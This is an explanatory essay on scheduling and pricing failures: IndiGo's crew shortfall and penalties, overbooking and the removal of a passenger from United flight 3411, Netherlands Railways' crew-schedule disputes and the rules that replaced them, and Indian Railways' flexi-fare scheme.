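IndiGo failed and its rivals didn't. Air India hired more pilots, though it was also hiring for a growing fleet and would have had some of them anyway. SpiceJet, a much smaller airline, leased aircraft from foreign companies for 15 of its 34 flights. IndiGo's co-founder Rahul Bhatia has argued that the duty rules could make Indian airlines less competitive, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't explain the difference between IndiGo and its rivals.

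### The penalties and the cases that followed

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million, and required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it will release in stages as it verifies reforms. Most of the fine was a charge of 3 million rupees a day for breaking the new duty rules during the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February, when the exemptions expired. If a captain costs the airline an assumed 30,000 rupees a day, the daily charge would have paid for about 100 captains, or a buffer of a little over 4%. The fine therefore charged IndiGo for having too few spare crew, but only for those 68 days and only after the rosters had failed.

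Other costs were larger. IndiGo told the government it had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees, and it gave 10,000-rupee vouchers to passengers whose flights it had cancelled or delayed by more than three hours. Its chief executive, Pieter Elbers, left. Its share of the domestic market fell from 63.6% in November to 59.6% in December. But The Week put it at 66% by August 2026, so passengers either forgave the airline or had few alternatives.

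Pilots challenged the exemptions in court. In December 2025 the Delhi High Court asked the regulator to answer a contempt plea (The Week, *Delhi HC asks DGCA to reply to contempt plea of pilots' body*, 2025). The regulator replied that the court had fixed the timetable, not the contents of the rules, and that it could still grant temporary exemptions.

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) opened a separate investigation on 4 February 2026 into whether IndiGo had abused its dominant position. It reasoned that the cancellations had withheld flights from the market and created an artificial scarcity, according to Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026). IndiGo offered commitments to settle the case. In its summary, included in the CCI's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026), IndiGo calls the disruption "a one-off event" that arose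 from "unfortunate and partially unforeseen circumstances", and says the DGCA reached the same conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the DGCA's published findings, which put planning and management first among the causes.

The offer covers days when IndiGo cancels more than 30% of its planned capacity for reasons within its control. On those days, the airline would convene a crisis group within 15 minutes, find passengers other flights within 48 to 72 hours, and limit fares on new bookings. These measures would help stranded passengers, but they apply only after the roster has failed. The commission suspended its investigation on 23 July while it considered the offer (InterGlobe Aviation's *Intimation under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)* (2026)). In mid-August it had still not decided (Prokerala's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications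 in antitrust cases* (2026)).

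## Overbooking and the removal of a passenger from United flight 3411

Airlines try to fill every seat, but some ticket holders never turn up, so a flight with exactly as many tickets sold as seats will usually take off with a few empty. *Overbooking* means selling more tickets than seats in the expectation that enough people will stay away. If too many arrive, the airline has to leave somebody behind, which the industry calls *denied boarding* or bumping. Bumping is voluntary when a passenger accepts an offer to travel later, and involuntary when the airline picks the passenger.

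### When to sell one more ticket

Suppose an aircraft has C seats, the airline has sold S tickets, and each ticket holder turns up with probability q, independently of the others. One more ticket brings in a fare of F. It causes an extra refusal only if its buyer turns up and at least C of the other S people do too. If each refusal costs the airline D, the extra ticket is worth selling as long as

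> F > D × q × P(at least C of the S ticket holders turn up)

Each extra ticket brings the airline another fare, but it also raises the expected cost of refusing someone a seat. At some point that cost exceeds the fare, and the airline should stop selling tickets.

On a hypothetical aircraft with 70 seats, a no-show rate of 5% and a fare of $200, the 71st ticket causes a refusal only if all 71 people turn up, which has a probability of 0.95⁷¹, or 2.6%. Each later ticket is riskier because one more person has to stay away to prevent an overflow. Two people have to stay away if the airline has sold 72 tickets, and three if it has sold 73.

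| Extra ticket | Chance that it causes a refusal | Expected cost if a refusal costs $400 | If it costs $800 | If it costs $2,000 | If it costs $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71st | 2.6% | $10 | $21 | $52 | $262 |
| 72nd | 11.8% | $47 | $94 | $236 | $1,179 |
| 73rd | 28.1% | $112 | $225 | $561 | $2,807 |
| 74th | 47.6% | $190 | $381 | $952 | $4,761 |
| 75th | 65.4% | $262 | $523 | $1,309 | $6,543 |
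| **Extra tickets sold** | | **4** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

The airline sells four extra tickets when refusing a passenger costs $400, two at $800, one at $2,000 and none at $10,000. The number of extra tickets therefore depends heavily on what the airline includes in this cost, D. Compensation and a hotel room are easy to count, but it is hard to put a dollar figure on a passenger missing a funeral.

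Families miss flights together, as do passengers delayed on the same connecting flight, so turnout varies more than the formula predicts. The no-show rate is also only a forecast.

United's behaviour after April 2017 fits the formula. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Questions, Answers, and Perspectives on the Current State of Airline Travel* (2018) records hearing testimony from Scott Kirby, then United's president. He said the airline had been willing to overbook about half of its flights on 50-seat jets by one passenger, but had stopped doing so. It was also reducing overbooking elsewhere, partly because staff could now offer up to $10,000 for a seat, which made refusals more expensive. The $10,000 is a maximum, so the last column of the table overstates the effect.

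### What happened on flight 3411

Flight 3411 was due to leave Chicago O'Hare for Louisville, Kentucky, at 17:40 on Sunday 9 April 2017. Republic Airlines operated the flight for United with a 70-seat aircraft. According to United's own review, reproduced at length in *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017), the flight was overbooked by one. Agents asked for volunteers and found none, so they denied boarding to a passenger who had no seat assignment yet, paid that passenger compensation and booked them on another flight, while everyone else was free to board.

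Meanwhile, an earlier flight to Louisville had a maintenance problem, and nobody knew whether it would leave. Four Republic crew members were booked on it so they could operate a flight from Louisville to Newark early on Monday. Without them, United expected to cancel at least the Newark flight and disrupt more than 100 passengers. United moved the crew members to flight 3411, which was already full.

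Agents offered the seated passengers $800 in travel credit, plus meals and a hotel, but nobody accepted. Leff reports in *United Reveals Play By Play Of Passenger Removal Incident to Congress* that United's letter to the Senate put the highest offer at $1,000. The agents then selected four people to leave. The first two, a couple, got off. The next two were David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, and his wife, Teresa. Dao refused to leave.

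One passenger now offered to give up a seat for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers for both Daos to stay. Others would leave only if United guaranteed that they would reach Louisville that night, which it couldn't do. A supervisor warned Dao that United would call the authorities. Security officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation came aboard and dragged him from his seat while other passengers filmed. His lawyer said he lost two front teeth, broke his nose and suffered a concussion (Toh, 2017, *Read United Airlines CEO’s Full Response to Lawmakers*). Dao ran back onto the aircraft, and the officers removed him again. The flight eventually left without the couple.

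Kirby told the senators that the crew's earlier flight had been cancelled, but according to Leff's summary of United's letter, it left close to midnight. If the crew had taken it, the rules on rest would have delayed Monday's flight, so in hindsight United removed four people to avoid a late departure, not a cancellation. Nobody at the gate could have known that. Klint reasonably asked why the four removed passengers didn't get the seats that the crew had given up on the late flight. Only one of the four travelled on it.

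### Crew seats and extra tickets

At the Senate hearing, Kirby said that overbooking had not caused the incident. Senator Maria Cantwell accused him of "parsing words" and said the airline should plan for its crews' seats in advance. Kirby replied that it normally did, by taking those seats off sale, but that this crew had needed them at the last minute.

Kirby was right about the cause. The agents had dealt with the one extra ticket before anyone boarded. If United had sold exactly 70 tickets and all 70 passengers had turned up, it would still have had to find four seats for the crew. This was a cascade in which a fault on one aircraft threatened a crew's next flight, and United protected that flight by taking four passengers' seats on another.

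Better forecasts would hardly have helped the Daos, although Cantwell's suggestion seems easy to follow because an airline can estimate how often crews will need seats at short notice. If crews need four seats on one flight in 100, each risk in the table rises by less than one percentage point and all four totals stay the same. The event is too rare to affect how many tickets the airline should sell. The outcome depended on how the airline behaved once it needed the seats.

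Overbooking also accounted for a minority of United's involuntary denied boardings. Kirby said about two-thirds had operational causes, such as bad weather that limits an aircraft's weight or a swap to a different aircraft. These can force the airline to remove 20 or 30 people from a flight, while overbooking usually leaves a flight one or two passengers over, and the airline can generally find volunteers. The proportions seem to differ between airlines. According to The National, Southwest announced in 2017 that it would stop overbooking and expected denied boardings to fall by 80%, which implies that overbooking caused most of Southwest's.

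### What the selection counted

United chose the four passengers who had to leave based on fare class and whether their itineraries were domestic, according to Toh. The Points Guy explained that United would bump passengers with frequent-flyer status only if no passengers without it remained. Cantwell, who said that airlines were "treating passengers as an algorithm", described Dao as a passenger who had paid the lowest fare, checked in late and had no frequent-flyer membership.

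An airline can use fare and status to estimate roughly how much business it risks by annoying a passenger, but it learns little from them about how badly that passenger needs to arrive. Senator Maggie Hassan objected that people with the cheapest tickets are often those who can't afford better ones, so the ranking puts the inconvenience on passengers with the least money.

United's selection procedure also did not distinguish between passengers at the gate and passengers already in their seats. At the gate, an agent can simply stop a passenger from boarding. A seated passenger has to agree to leave, and if he won't, the airline must offer more compensation, choose someone else or use force. United had no figure for the harm that removing a passenger might cause.

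United followed most of the federal rules on bumping passengers, but a passenger was still injured. At the time, the rules capped the compensation an airline had to pay a bumped passenger at $1,350. The Department of Transportation (2017) found that United's selection criteria were not discriminatory, but that United had violated the rules by initially paying one passenger too little and by not giving the Daos written notice of their rights at the airport. Witnesses disagreed about whether United had offered to let one of the Daos stay on the flight, and the department could not settle the point. It took no enforcement action.

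Software played only a modest part in this. A supervisor asked for the officers, and Ginger Evans, Chicago's aviation commissioner, told the senators that the officers had broken her department's procedures. Oscar Munoz, United's chief executive, put much of the blame on company policy, saying in his *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* (2017) that employees "did not have the authority to do what was right". The staff had four names from the ranking, and the limit on offers left them few ways to avoid using them.

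Even if United had counted the public reaction as a cost, that might not have protected Dao. United's share price fell after the incident, but within four weeks it was higher than on the day itself, as Senator Roger Wicker pointed out at the hearing. Wicker took this to mean that passengers had nowhere else to go, while Kirby credited United's promise to improve. Share prices move for many reasons, but an airline with few competitors can hurt a passenger badly without losing much money, so its own losses are a poor measure of the harm.

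### Paying people to stay behind

An airline that needs four seats can keep raising its offer until four people accept. Suppose the four most flexible passengers would give up their seats for $1,000, $1,200, $1,400 and $1,600. Offering $1,600 to each attracts all four and costs $6,400. Three of them get more than they would have accepted, and nobody is worse off than if they had flown. Bumping four people under the old cap would have cost at most $5,400, saving the airline at least $1,000, but it might have picked somebody who would not have given up the seat for $5,000.

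United promised in 2017 to collect bids at check-in and through its app. Passengers would name a price, and United would pay that price to those it selected. If passengers bid honestly, the same four seats would cost $5,200, less than the maximum cost of bumping. Passengers have a reason to ask for more than the least they would accept, but those who ask for too much lose to a lower bidder. Having bids on file would also help when a crew needs seats at the last minute.

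Most United passengers who gave up seats in 2016 were already volunteers, about 60,000 compared with 3,765 who were refused boarding involuntarily. Auctions get expensive when 20 or 30 people have to leave at once, because the airline must offer enough to persuade increasingly reluctant passengers. Money is also not always what passengers want. On flight 3411, some would have accepted a later flight that arrived the same night. United's planned team addresses that problem more directly than a larger voucher, by finding alternatives that include other airlines, nearby airports and ground transport.

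### The case for overbooking

In the 70-seat example, an airline that sells no extra tickets flies with an average of 3.5 empty seats. Selling four extra tickets fills an average of 2.9 of them. More people travel on the same aircraft, so the cost per passenger falls and a competitive airline can lower its fares.

Sally Greenberg of the National Consumers League told the senators that this reasoning was out of date. People used to reserve several flights and pay only for the one they took. Now they pay in advance, so a no-show costs the airline nothing and overbooking lets it collect twice for one seat. She was right that airlines no longer need overbooking to protect themselves against unpaid reservations, but an empty seat is still wasted if somebody else wants to travel.

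It is less certain that passengers share the gain. Sharon Pinkerton of Airlines for America, the industry's trade group, told the hearing that average fares had fallen 26% since 2000 after inflation, but too much else had changed for that to show what overbooking contributed. Greenberg said that four airlines controlled 80% of US flights, which would make it easier for them to keep the savings. The argument for overbooking is strongest when the airline pays volunteers enough to stay behind, because then the people who are delayed have agreed to it.

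### New rules and later bumping rates

United changed several rules within three weeks. It limited calling the police and making seated passengers give up their places to matters of safety or security. Travelling crews had to be booked at least 60 minutes before departure unless seats were open. Munoz also promised less overbooking on small aircraft and on the last flight of the day, where volunteers are harder to find.

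The higher limit on offers changes the cost of a refusal, while the rules on seated passengers and crews are constraints, which have side effects of their own. A crew that misses the 60-minute deadline may not reach its next flight, and United could then have to cancel it. In that case, protecting the passengers on the first flight would disrupt the travel of those on the second, although no one would be physically removed.

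Hassan's bill, the TICKETS Act, would have banned involuntary bumping after boarding. Congress included a version of the ban in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, with exceptions for safety, security, health and disruptive behaviour. Regulators raised the cap on mandatory compensation to $1,550 in 2021 and $2,150 in January 2025, though airlines may pay more.

In 2016, United involuntarily denied boarding to about one passenger in 23,000, or 0.43 per 10,000. In the first half of 2025, eight years after the incident, Frontier involuntarily bumped 2.79 passengers per 10,000, more than six times United's 2016 rate, according to Aviation A2Z (2025). American bumped 7,163 people, the most of any airline, and Delta bumped none.

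American and its regional partners scheduled 985,078 domestic flights in those six months, according to the Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026), so American bumped roughly one person for every 138 flights. Delta and its partners scheduled 792,127. Delta also faces breakdowns and bad weather, which suggests that an airline can handle even operational seat shortages with volunteers if it is willing to pay them.

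## Netherlands Railways' crew schedules and the strikes of 2001

In June 2001 Netherlands Railways, the main Dutch passenger operator, introduced crew schedules meant to stop one late train from delaying the next. Southwest and IndiGo left their crews too little room to recover from disruptions, but the Dutch planners made recovery their main aim. As a side effect, their schedules made the staff's work more monotonous and left a few depots to deal with most of the aggressive passengers. Strikes by drivers and conductors stopped the trains before the new schedules had started.

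### Why the railway tied crews to a few routes

The company had about 3,000 drivers and 3,500 conductors at 29 depots and ran some 5,000 trains on a working day. Most duties were varied, and a conductor from any depot could work on almost any line. This helped delays spread, because a driver who changes trains three times a day can carry a delay to three other trains.

*Crew Scheduling for Netherlands Railways* (Kroon and Fischetti, 2000) described the planned remedy. A driver and a conductor would work together all day, generally staying with one train until their meal break and with another after it. Crews for each *train series*, a regular direct service between two end stations, would come only from depots where some of its trains started or finished.

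A train used to need a vehicle, a driver and a conductor in place before it could leave. If each is late 2% of the time, independently of the others, 5.9% of trains leave late. If the driver and conductor always arrive together, the figure falls to 4.0%, and if they arrive on the same vehicle they then take out, it falls to 2%.

Staff called the new schedules *Rondjes om de Kerk*, or "Church Circles", after the idea of walking round and round the village church.

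### How TURNI builds a schedule

The railway generated the duties with TURNI, a program from the Italian firm Double-Click that it had used since 2000. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes the model, which has the same form as the three-flight example at the start, except that the cost is mainly the number of duties and each trip needs at least one crew instead of exactly one.

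TURNI also accepts constraints on a whole depot. For example, the average duty at each depot may last no more than eight hours. An average is one sum divided by another, which this kind of model can't handle directly, but multiplying out gives a constraint that it can:

> (l₁ − 8)x₁ + (l₂ − 8)x₂ + … + (lₙ − 8)xₙ ≤ 0

The sum runs over the possible duties of one depot, lⱼ is the length of duty j in hours, and xⱼ is 1 if the schedule includes that duty. A 9-hour duty adds 1 to the total and a 7.5-hour duty subtracts 0.5, so the depot needs two of the shorter duties to offset each long one. Planners can limit average night work or any other average in the same way.

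One working day for the drivers alone has about 14,000 trips and needs about 1,000 duties. Nobody could list every legal duty for that many trips, so TURNI creates them as it goes, a method called *column generation*. It gives each trip a value, which is higher for trips that are hard to cover. It then searches for new duties whose trips have a total value greater than the duty's cost, picks the best schedule it can from the duties found so far, and adjusts the values. After some rounds, it fixes the most efficient duties and repeats the process on the remaining trips. For one typical Tuesday with 14,678 trips, it found a schedule of 971 duties in about four hours on an ordinary PC, and one of 965 after nearly fifteen hours.

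### What the rules left out

The planners had tried to prevent monotony with a strict rule on variety, which Kroon and Fischetti called a key issue in whether crews would accept their duties. Any duty longer than five and a half hours, unless it involved a long intercity service, had to include at least two of the following: two train series, two types of train, or two corridors of the network. The planners also added a safeguard against "artificial variation", in which a token trip on a second series would satisfy the rule.

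But the rule required only a second kind of work and did not limit repetition. A duty would pass even if the crew ran up and down one line four times before lunch and another line four times afterwards.

The plan as Kroon and Fischetti described it had no rule on aggressive passengers, and tying each train series to a few depots concentrated the problem. There was a lot of aggression on the line through Zoetermeer, near The Hague. Abbink and colleagues wrote that under the Church Circles, the depot at The Hague did all the work on that line.

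Suppose a line like this needs 40 conductors' duties a day and the nearest depot supplies 100. If that depot works the whole line, 40% of its duties are on it. If four depots of the same size share the line equally, 10% of each depot's duties are on it. Both plans involve 40 duties on the line, so even if the program added a penalty for every duty on an aggressive line, the total penalty would be the same. The program would need a rule about how the work is shared to favour the second plan.

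One could defend the plan as a deliberate trade-off. Jonkhoff (2001), writing in a Dutch economics journal that April, judged that it made train staff worse off and management and customers better off. Because passengers far outnumber conductors, this might have been worthwhile if the trains had become more punctual and the staff had kept working. The railway also had a less respectable motive, so at least some of what the crews disliked was intentional. According to Eurofound's *Agreement reached at Dutch Railways, while further privatisation is halted* (2001), management readily admitted that fixed routes would help suppress unrest by confining activists to their own regions.

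### Consultation and strikes

Abbink and colleagues wrote that the unions had been involved in developing the Church Circles and that all obstacles seemed to be out of the way, until the details came out in early 2001 and the crews objected. This is broadly right about the unions, which had agreed to the plan in 1999, but some staff had already objected in September 2000, when unofficial strikers blockaded the company's offices. Eurofound's *Wildcat strikes against railway organisation plan* (2000) reported their complaints that driving could become boring and that the same conductors would always face the aggression. The largest rail union did not officially support the strikers. Most employees had accepted the plan when management presented it, and the union considered itself bound by its own approval.

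Union leaders approved the plan again in January 2001, after management changed it slightly to give staff at smaller stations more variety, but their members rejected it in March. Two arbitrators advised management to postpone the schedules, and it refused. A court sided with management because there was too little time to change plans, according to Eurofound's *Rail unions threaten strikes as arbitration fails* (2001). Strikes stopped the trains in the first half of April.

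The agreement of 23 April let the Church Circles start on 10 June as planned, but it also allowed the company's works council, which represents employees, to design an alternative. According to Eurofound's *New agreement reached at Dutch railways* (2001), the alternative had to reduce delays and allow for growing passenger numbers without extra money or resources. If management rejected it, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

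The first day went quietly, but through the rest of June the railway took lines out of service daily because it lacked trains and staff. Management put absence at about 15% and the works council at 25% to 30%, according to Eurofound's *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union* (2001). Management also began asking all employees what they thought of the schedules, which the unions said was six months too late.

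Punctuality for 2001 was 79.9%, just under the target of 80%, and the chief executive and the board resigned in January 2002 (Eurofound, *Dutch Railways board and managers resign*, 2002). A speaker in a parliamentary record on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, said punctuality had at one point fallen below 70% and blamed labour relations above all. The year is a poor test of the Church Circles, because strikes, absence and a shortage of trains would have delayed services under any crew schedule. But the case for the schedules assumed that crews would turn up as before, and the schedules made that less likely.

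### How the works council found the missing rules

The works council hired two consultancies, one of them the logistics firm ORTEC. In the first months, the project team talked with 700 people from all the depots and listed their complaints. Abbink and colleagues wrote that the complaints could have filled a book, but that the recurring request was for more variety.

The team then picked 300 employees at random and divided them into four groups of 75, each of which met for several two-day conferences. Between meetings, ORTEC and the railway's logistics department translated the groups' preferences into settings for TURNI and ran it hundreds of times. They compared the schedules by the number of duties, the number of times crews changed trains, and the number of routes and types of train at each depot. They presented the results at the conferences so that the groups could see the effects of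 their proposals. This narrowed the suggestions to five alternatives. On 22 May 2002 the works council chose one called "Sharing Sweet and Sour". Management accepted it after long negotiations over the exact limits, and these negotiations also relied on TURNI.

The conferences worked better than asking the unions to approve a plan, because they gave staff actual schedules to object to. A rule that assigns each train series to the depots at its ends seems harmless, and few people could work out from it what their own shifts would look like. Choosing participants at random also brought in employees whom neither the union leaders nor the activists necessarily spoke for.

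The strikers of September 2000 had identified both of the missing constraints nine months before the schedules began, without any conferences or computer runs. Consultation can find an omission, as can the formal methods, discussed later, for asking people about side effects, but somebody with the power to change the rules has to act on the answer. The works council took 13 months to choose its alternative, and the new duties began seven months after that. Consultation can therefore work for an annual timetable, but it is too slow for rescheduling during a snowstorm.

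### Sharing Sweet and Sour

The new rules treated some work as sweet, such as intercity trains and varied routes, and some as sour, such as old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. They set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum share of work on high-aggression lines. They also capped the standard deviation of such shares across depots to keep them reasonably close.

For monotony, the designers divided the network into routes and defined the *repetition in duty* (RID) of each duty:

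> RID = number of routes in the duty ÷ number of different routes in the duty

A route counts each time the crew works it in the top number, but only once in the bottom one. The average over all duties had to be below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0. Here are two invented duties:

| Duty | Routes, in order | Routes worked | Different routes | RID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle | A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
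| Varied | A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |

If A and B belong to different train series and corridors, the shuttle duty satisfies the old rule on variety. The new rules allow such monotonous duties but count them against their depot. In a constraint of the same form as the one for duty length, the shuttle duty adds 1.0 to the depot's total and the varied duty subtracts 1.0. If a depot had only these two kinds of duty, fewer than half could be shuttles. The tighter national limit would hold shuttles below 35% across the country.

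On the Zoetermeer line, crews from Eindhoven, Heerlen and Venlo took over some of the trips. Crews from The Hague still did most of the work, but they saw even this limited sharing as a major step forward. Crews from the other depots now faced aggression on a line they had not worked under the Church Circles, so the plan depended on their willingness to help.

TURNI generated the duties for both the Church Circles and their replacement, so the optimiser itself did not make the first plan unacceptable, though it may have made such a plan easier to produce. Until about 2000, planners often made a new schedule by modifying the previous one, which preserved much of what crews liked about it even if no one had written it down. TURNI let the railway redesign everything at once, which left only the written rules to protect the crews. The solution also required TURNI, because the new rules were too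 complicated for planners to apply efficiently by hand.

### What the new rules cost and what they achieved

Abbink and colleagues put the savings at about $4.8 million a year, or 1.2% of personnel costs. They compared the 2003 and 2004 timetables and found that the workload rose by 3.2%, because the railway ran more trains, but the number of duties rose by only 1.2%. The difference of about 2% was worth over $7 million a year, and management gave up part of that saving to make the schedules more acceptable to staff.

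Crews had already begun working under Sharing Sweet and Sour on 15 December 2002, however, so both timetables seem to have used the new rules. The savings show that planners could satisfy those rules efficiently, but not that the rules cost less than the Church Circles. The works council did have to design the new rules without extra money.

Punctuality rose from about 80% to about 85% after the change, counting trains up to three minutes late as on time. Abbink and colleagues attributed part of the rise to more reliable trains and better track maintenance, but could not separate the effects. They also had a stake in the result, since the five authors included employees of the railway and of ORTEC, and Fischetti was affiliated with the company that developed TURNI. They acknowledged that traffic controllers, the only group to complain, found the more complex duties harder to rebuild after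 a severe disruption.

The controllers' complaint came up again after major disruptions around Utrecht and Amsterdam in 2015. *Rapport onderzoek inzetmodel* (2016), a report by Netherlands Railways (NS), describes an earlier test of Sharing Sweet and Sour against strict shuttle duties, in which each crew works back and forth between two stations. The test covered 20 blockages of three or four hours. When controllers repaired the schedule by hand, service recovered better with shuttle duties. But shuttle duties would have needed over 20% more staff, and Sharing Sweet and Sour did about as well once software helped with the repairs. The railway chose to invest in the software.

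Variety can also help with recovery because, according to the NS report, crews who know many routes and types of train give controllers more ways to fill a gap. The rules written for the crews' benefit therefore also gave controllers some slack, although the railway had to pay for the training.

### Later complaints and fairness between individuals

The disputes continued despite the rules. For 2005 the railway planned to cut the minimum time for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20, because its analyses predicted little harm to punctuality. By 2014 crews were complaining of breaks as short as 11 minutes between trains, according to NL Times' *Short breaks long trips anger train conductors* (2014), though late running may have caused these.

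Monotony returned in 2016, and staff feared that the 2017 timetable would revive the Church Circles. The railway denied this but conceded that the duties lacked variety (NL Times, *NS promises more work variety for train drivers, conductors*, 2016). The drivers' and conductors' union called a strike for 23 December. A court banned it until 6 January, mainly because the police were too stretched to keep crowded stations safe days after the terrorist attack on a Berlin Christmas market (Houweling and Zwanenburg, *The influence of the threat of terrorism on the right to strike*, 2017). The Sharing Sweet and Sour rules were still in use that summer, so they evidently did not guarantee variety.

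*Optimising Fair Work Allocation* (Van Rossum, 2025), a doctoral thesis that the railway partly funded, identifies two weaknesses in the rules. The rules apply to depots, so they guarantee nothing to individual employees. They also apply to the standard weekly duties that planners draw up months ahead, and later timetable changes can produce duties that break the rules.

In a test for *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns*, Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) planned seven weeks of work for 219 conductors at Utrecht, the largest depot. They set three targets for each person: an average duty of at most 7.5 hours, at least 30% of working time on the more attractive trains, and at most 18% on work with a high risk of aggression. The depot met all three on average, with 7.2 hours, 32% and 16%. But when the program ignored individual totals, only 72% of conductors met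 the target for duty length, 69% the one for attractive trains and 65% the one for aggression.

They then had the program plan one day at a time and keep a running score for each conductor. Someone below a minimum target gets a credit for suitable work in the next day's plan:

> credit = 3,000 × (target − score so far) ÷ target

A conductor who has spent 24% of her time on attractive trains, against a target of 30%, is a fifth short and gets a credit of 600. The credit makes the program more likely to assign such a train to her than to a colleague who has already met the target. With these credits, the shares of conductors meeting the three targets rose to 97%, 90% and 76%. The share meeting the aggression target rose least, perhaps because the depot's average was already close to the limit, which left little room to move the work around. In larger tests for the thesis, with up to 572 conductors,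 a further developed version of the method satisfied the individual rules for an average of 95.2% of employees. As of 2025, the railway was considering a planning process built on such rules.

Breugem (2020), in *Crew Planning at Netherlands Railways*, studied how the Utrecht depot could divide duties among groups of employees who rotate through the same roster. Dividing the sweet and sour work as evenly as possible had the side effect of making the rosters less attractive overall. A group's fair share of duties may fit together badly, leaving its members with short rests or overloaded weeks. Breugem's method produces a range of rosters, from the most equal to the most attractive, for people to choose from.

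## Fares that ignored passengers' alternatives at Indian Railways and airlines

Passengers who dislike a fare can take another train, fly or stay at home, so anyone who sets fares needs to consider what they will do instead. Indian Railways introduced a fare rule in 2016 that ignored these alternatives. A standard method for selling airline seats forecasts demand, but it assumes that people who buy expensive tickets would buy them whatever else was on sale.

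### How flexi-fare worked

On 9 September 2016 the state-owned railway began charging *flexi-fares* on 142 of its premier Rajdhani, Duronto and Shatabdi trains. The first 10% of berths sold at the normal fare, according to the Ministry of Railways (2018), and the fare rose by 10% with every further 10% of berths sold. It stopped at 1.5 times the normal fare in most classes and 1.4 times in AC 3-tier, the air-conditioned coaches with berths stacked three high. First-class fares stayed fixed.

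In AC 3-tier on the Rajdhani from New Delhi to Mumbai, the normal fare was 1,628 rupees and the first increase took it to 1,791, according to Oneindia's *Train journey set to get costlier as Railway introduces dynamic pricing system*. For 100 berths, leaving aside supplements and a separate quota of last-minute tickets, the rule gives these fares:

| Berth sold | Multiple of normal fare | Fare in rupees |
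| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st to 10th | 1.0 | 1,628 |
| 11th to 20th | 1.1 | 1,791 |
| 21st to 30th | 1.2 | 1,954 |
| 31st to 40th | 1.3 | 2,116 |
| 41st to 100th | 1.4 | 2,279 |

If every berth sells, the average fare is 30% above normal. The railway would earn slightly more from 79 passengers than it used to earn from 100, so the rule could drive away a fifth of the passengers on a full train and still raise revenue.

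The fare depended only on the share of berths already sold and reached its maximum at 40%, so everyone who booked late paid the highest fare even if the train was going to leave half empty. Flexi-fares only went up, whereas an airline can cut its prices when a flight sells slowly. Even on the day of travel, the railway sold leftover berths at the last price it had charged, as The Hindu's *How does this system work?* explained.

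Because first-class fares were fixed, a ticket in a lower class could cost more than one in first class. The railway foresaw this, and The News Minute's *Rajdhani, Shatabdi to have surge pricing like Ola and Uber* reported that it would tell buyers when a ticket cost more than one in the next class. However, the railway's comparison of the two prices had no effect on the fare.

### What the national auditor found

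Indian Railways considered raising fares only in peak months, only on trains that were consistently full, or on all premier trains regardless of demand, according to *Report No. 5 of 2018 (Railways)* by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). The railway chose the last option, at a time when it wanted an extra 58 billion rupees a year from passengers.

Indian Railways already had some evidence that raising fares as seats sold was risky. Its Suvidha trains, which ran at busy times, also priced seats this way. Between April and August 2016, 54% of their AC 3-tier berths and 65% of their AC 2-tier berths were empty.

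The auditor compared the first 11 months of flexi-fare with the same months a year earlier. Earnings on the 142 trains rose by 5.52 billion rupees (₹552 crore, or a little over $80 million), but the number of passengers fell by 656,570, even though the railway had increased the number of berths by 3%. The report's text also gives the drop as 675,000, which newspapers repeated, but this looks like 657,000 with two digits swapped.

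| Train and class | Passengers | Earnings | Earnings per passenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajdhani, AC 2-tier | −12.2% | +6.0% | +21% |
| Rajdhani, AC 3-tier | +1.2% | +20.4% | +19% |
| Duronto, AC 2-tier | −2.8% | +16.5% | +20% |
| Duronto, AC 3-tier | −1.9% | +15.5% | +18% |
| Duronto, sleeper | +4.4% | +25.3% | +20% |
| Shatabdi, chair car | −4.9% | +15.2% | +21% |
| **All** | **−2.7%** | **+16.3%** | **+19%** |

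Passengers paid about a fifth more in every class, but their reactions differed greatly between classes. On the Rajdhani trains, AC 2-tier lost one passenger in eight. Sleeper class, which has no air conditioning and is the cheapest overnight option on these trains, gained passengers about as fast as the railway added berths. Most people in sleeper class presumably could not afford to fly, so they paid the higher fare.

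Across all the premier trains, the share of empty berths rose from 7% to 17% in AC 2-tier and from under 1% to over 4% in AC 3-tier. In chair cars, the share of empty seats rose from 20% to 26%.

The scheme worked if its objective was to increase revenue. The auditor wanted the railway to increase passenger numbers as well, but the two goals can conflict. According to the auditor's figures, when the railway cut chair-car fares between Bengaluru and Mysuru in December 2016, it carried 14% more passengers on that stretch but earned over a fifth less.

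The auditor had more praise for a 10% rebate on berths still empty shortly before departure. On the Rajdhani trains, late sales in AC 2-tier rose by 60% and earnings from them by 86%, so the average late fare rose by 16%, which a discount can't explain. The comparison was between October–November and January–February, and on the day the rebate began the railway also cut its quota of expensive last-minute tickets from 30% of berths to 10%. Either the season or the smaller quota may have mattered more than the rebate.

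### Where the passengers went

The auditor concluded that passengers had moved to slower trains and to airlines. In October 2016 the Duronto from Jaipur to Mumbai filled 37% of its AC 3-tier berths, while a slower train on the same route filled 91%. The Rajdhani between Secunderabad and Delhi filled 65% of its AC 2-tier berths, while a slower train reached 145%. Occupancy can exceed 100% because several passengers can use one berth on different parts of the journey.

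These comparisons are weaker than they look. The auditor picked premier trains that were less than 75% full and gave no figures for the same trains before flexi-fare, so some of them may always have been emptier than their slower rivals. The railway replied that low occupancy was normal in the low season, and the auditor answered that October is a peak month. That answer is fair, but it doesn't make up for the missing earlier figures.

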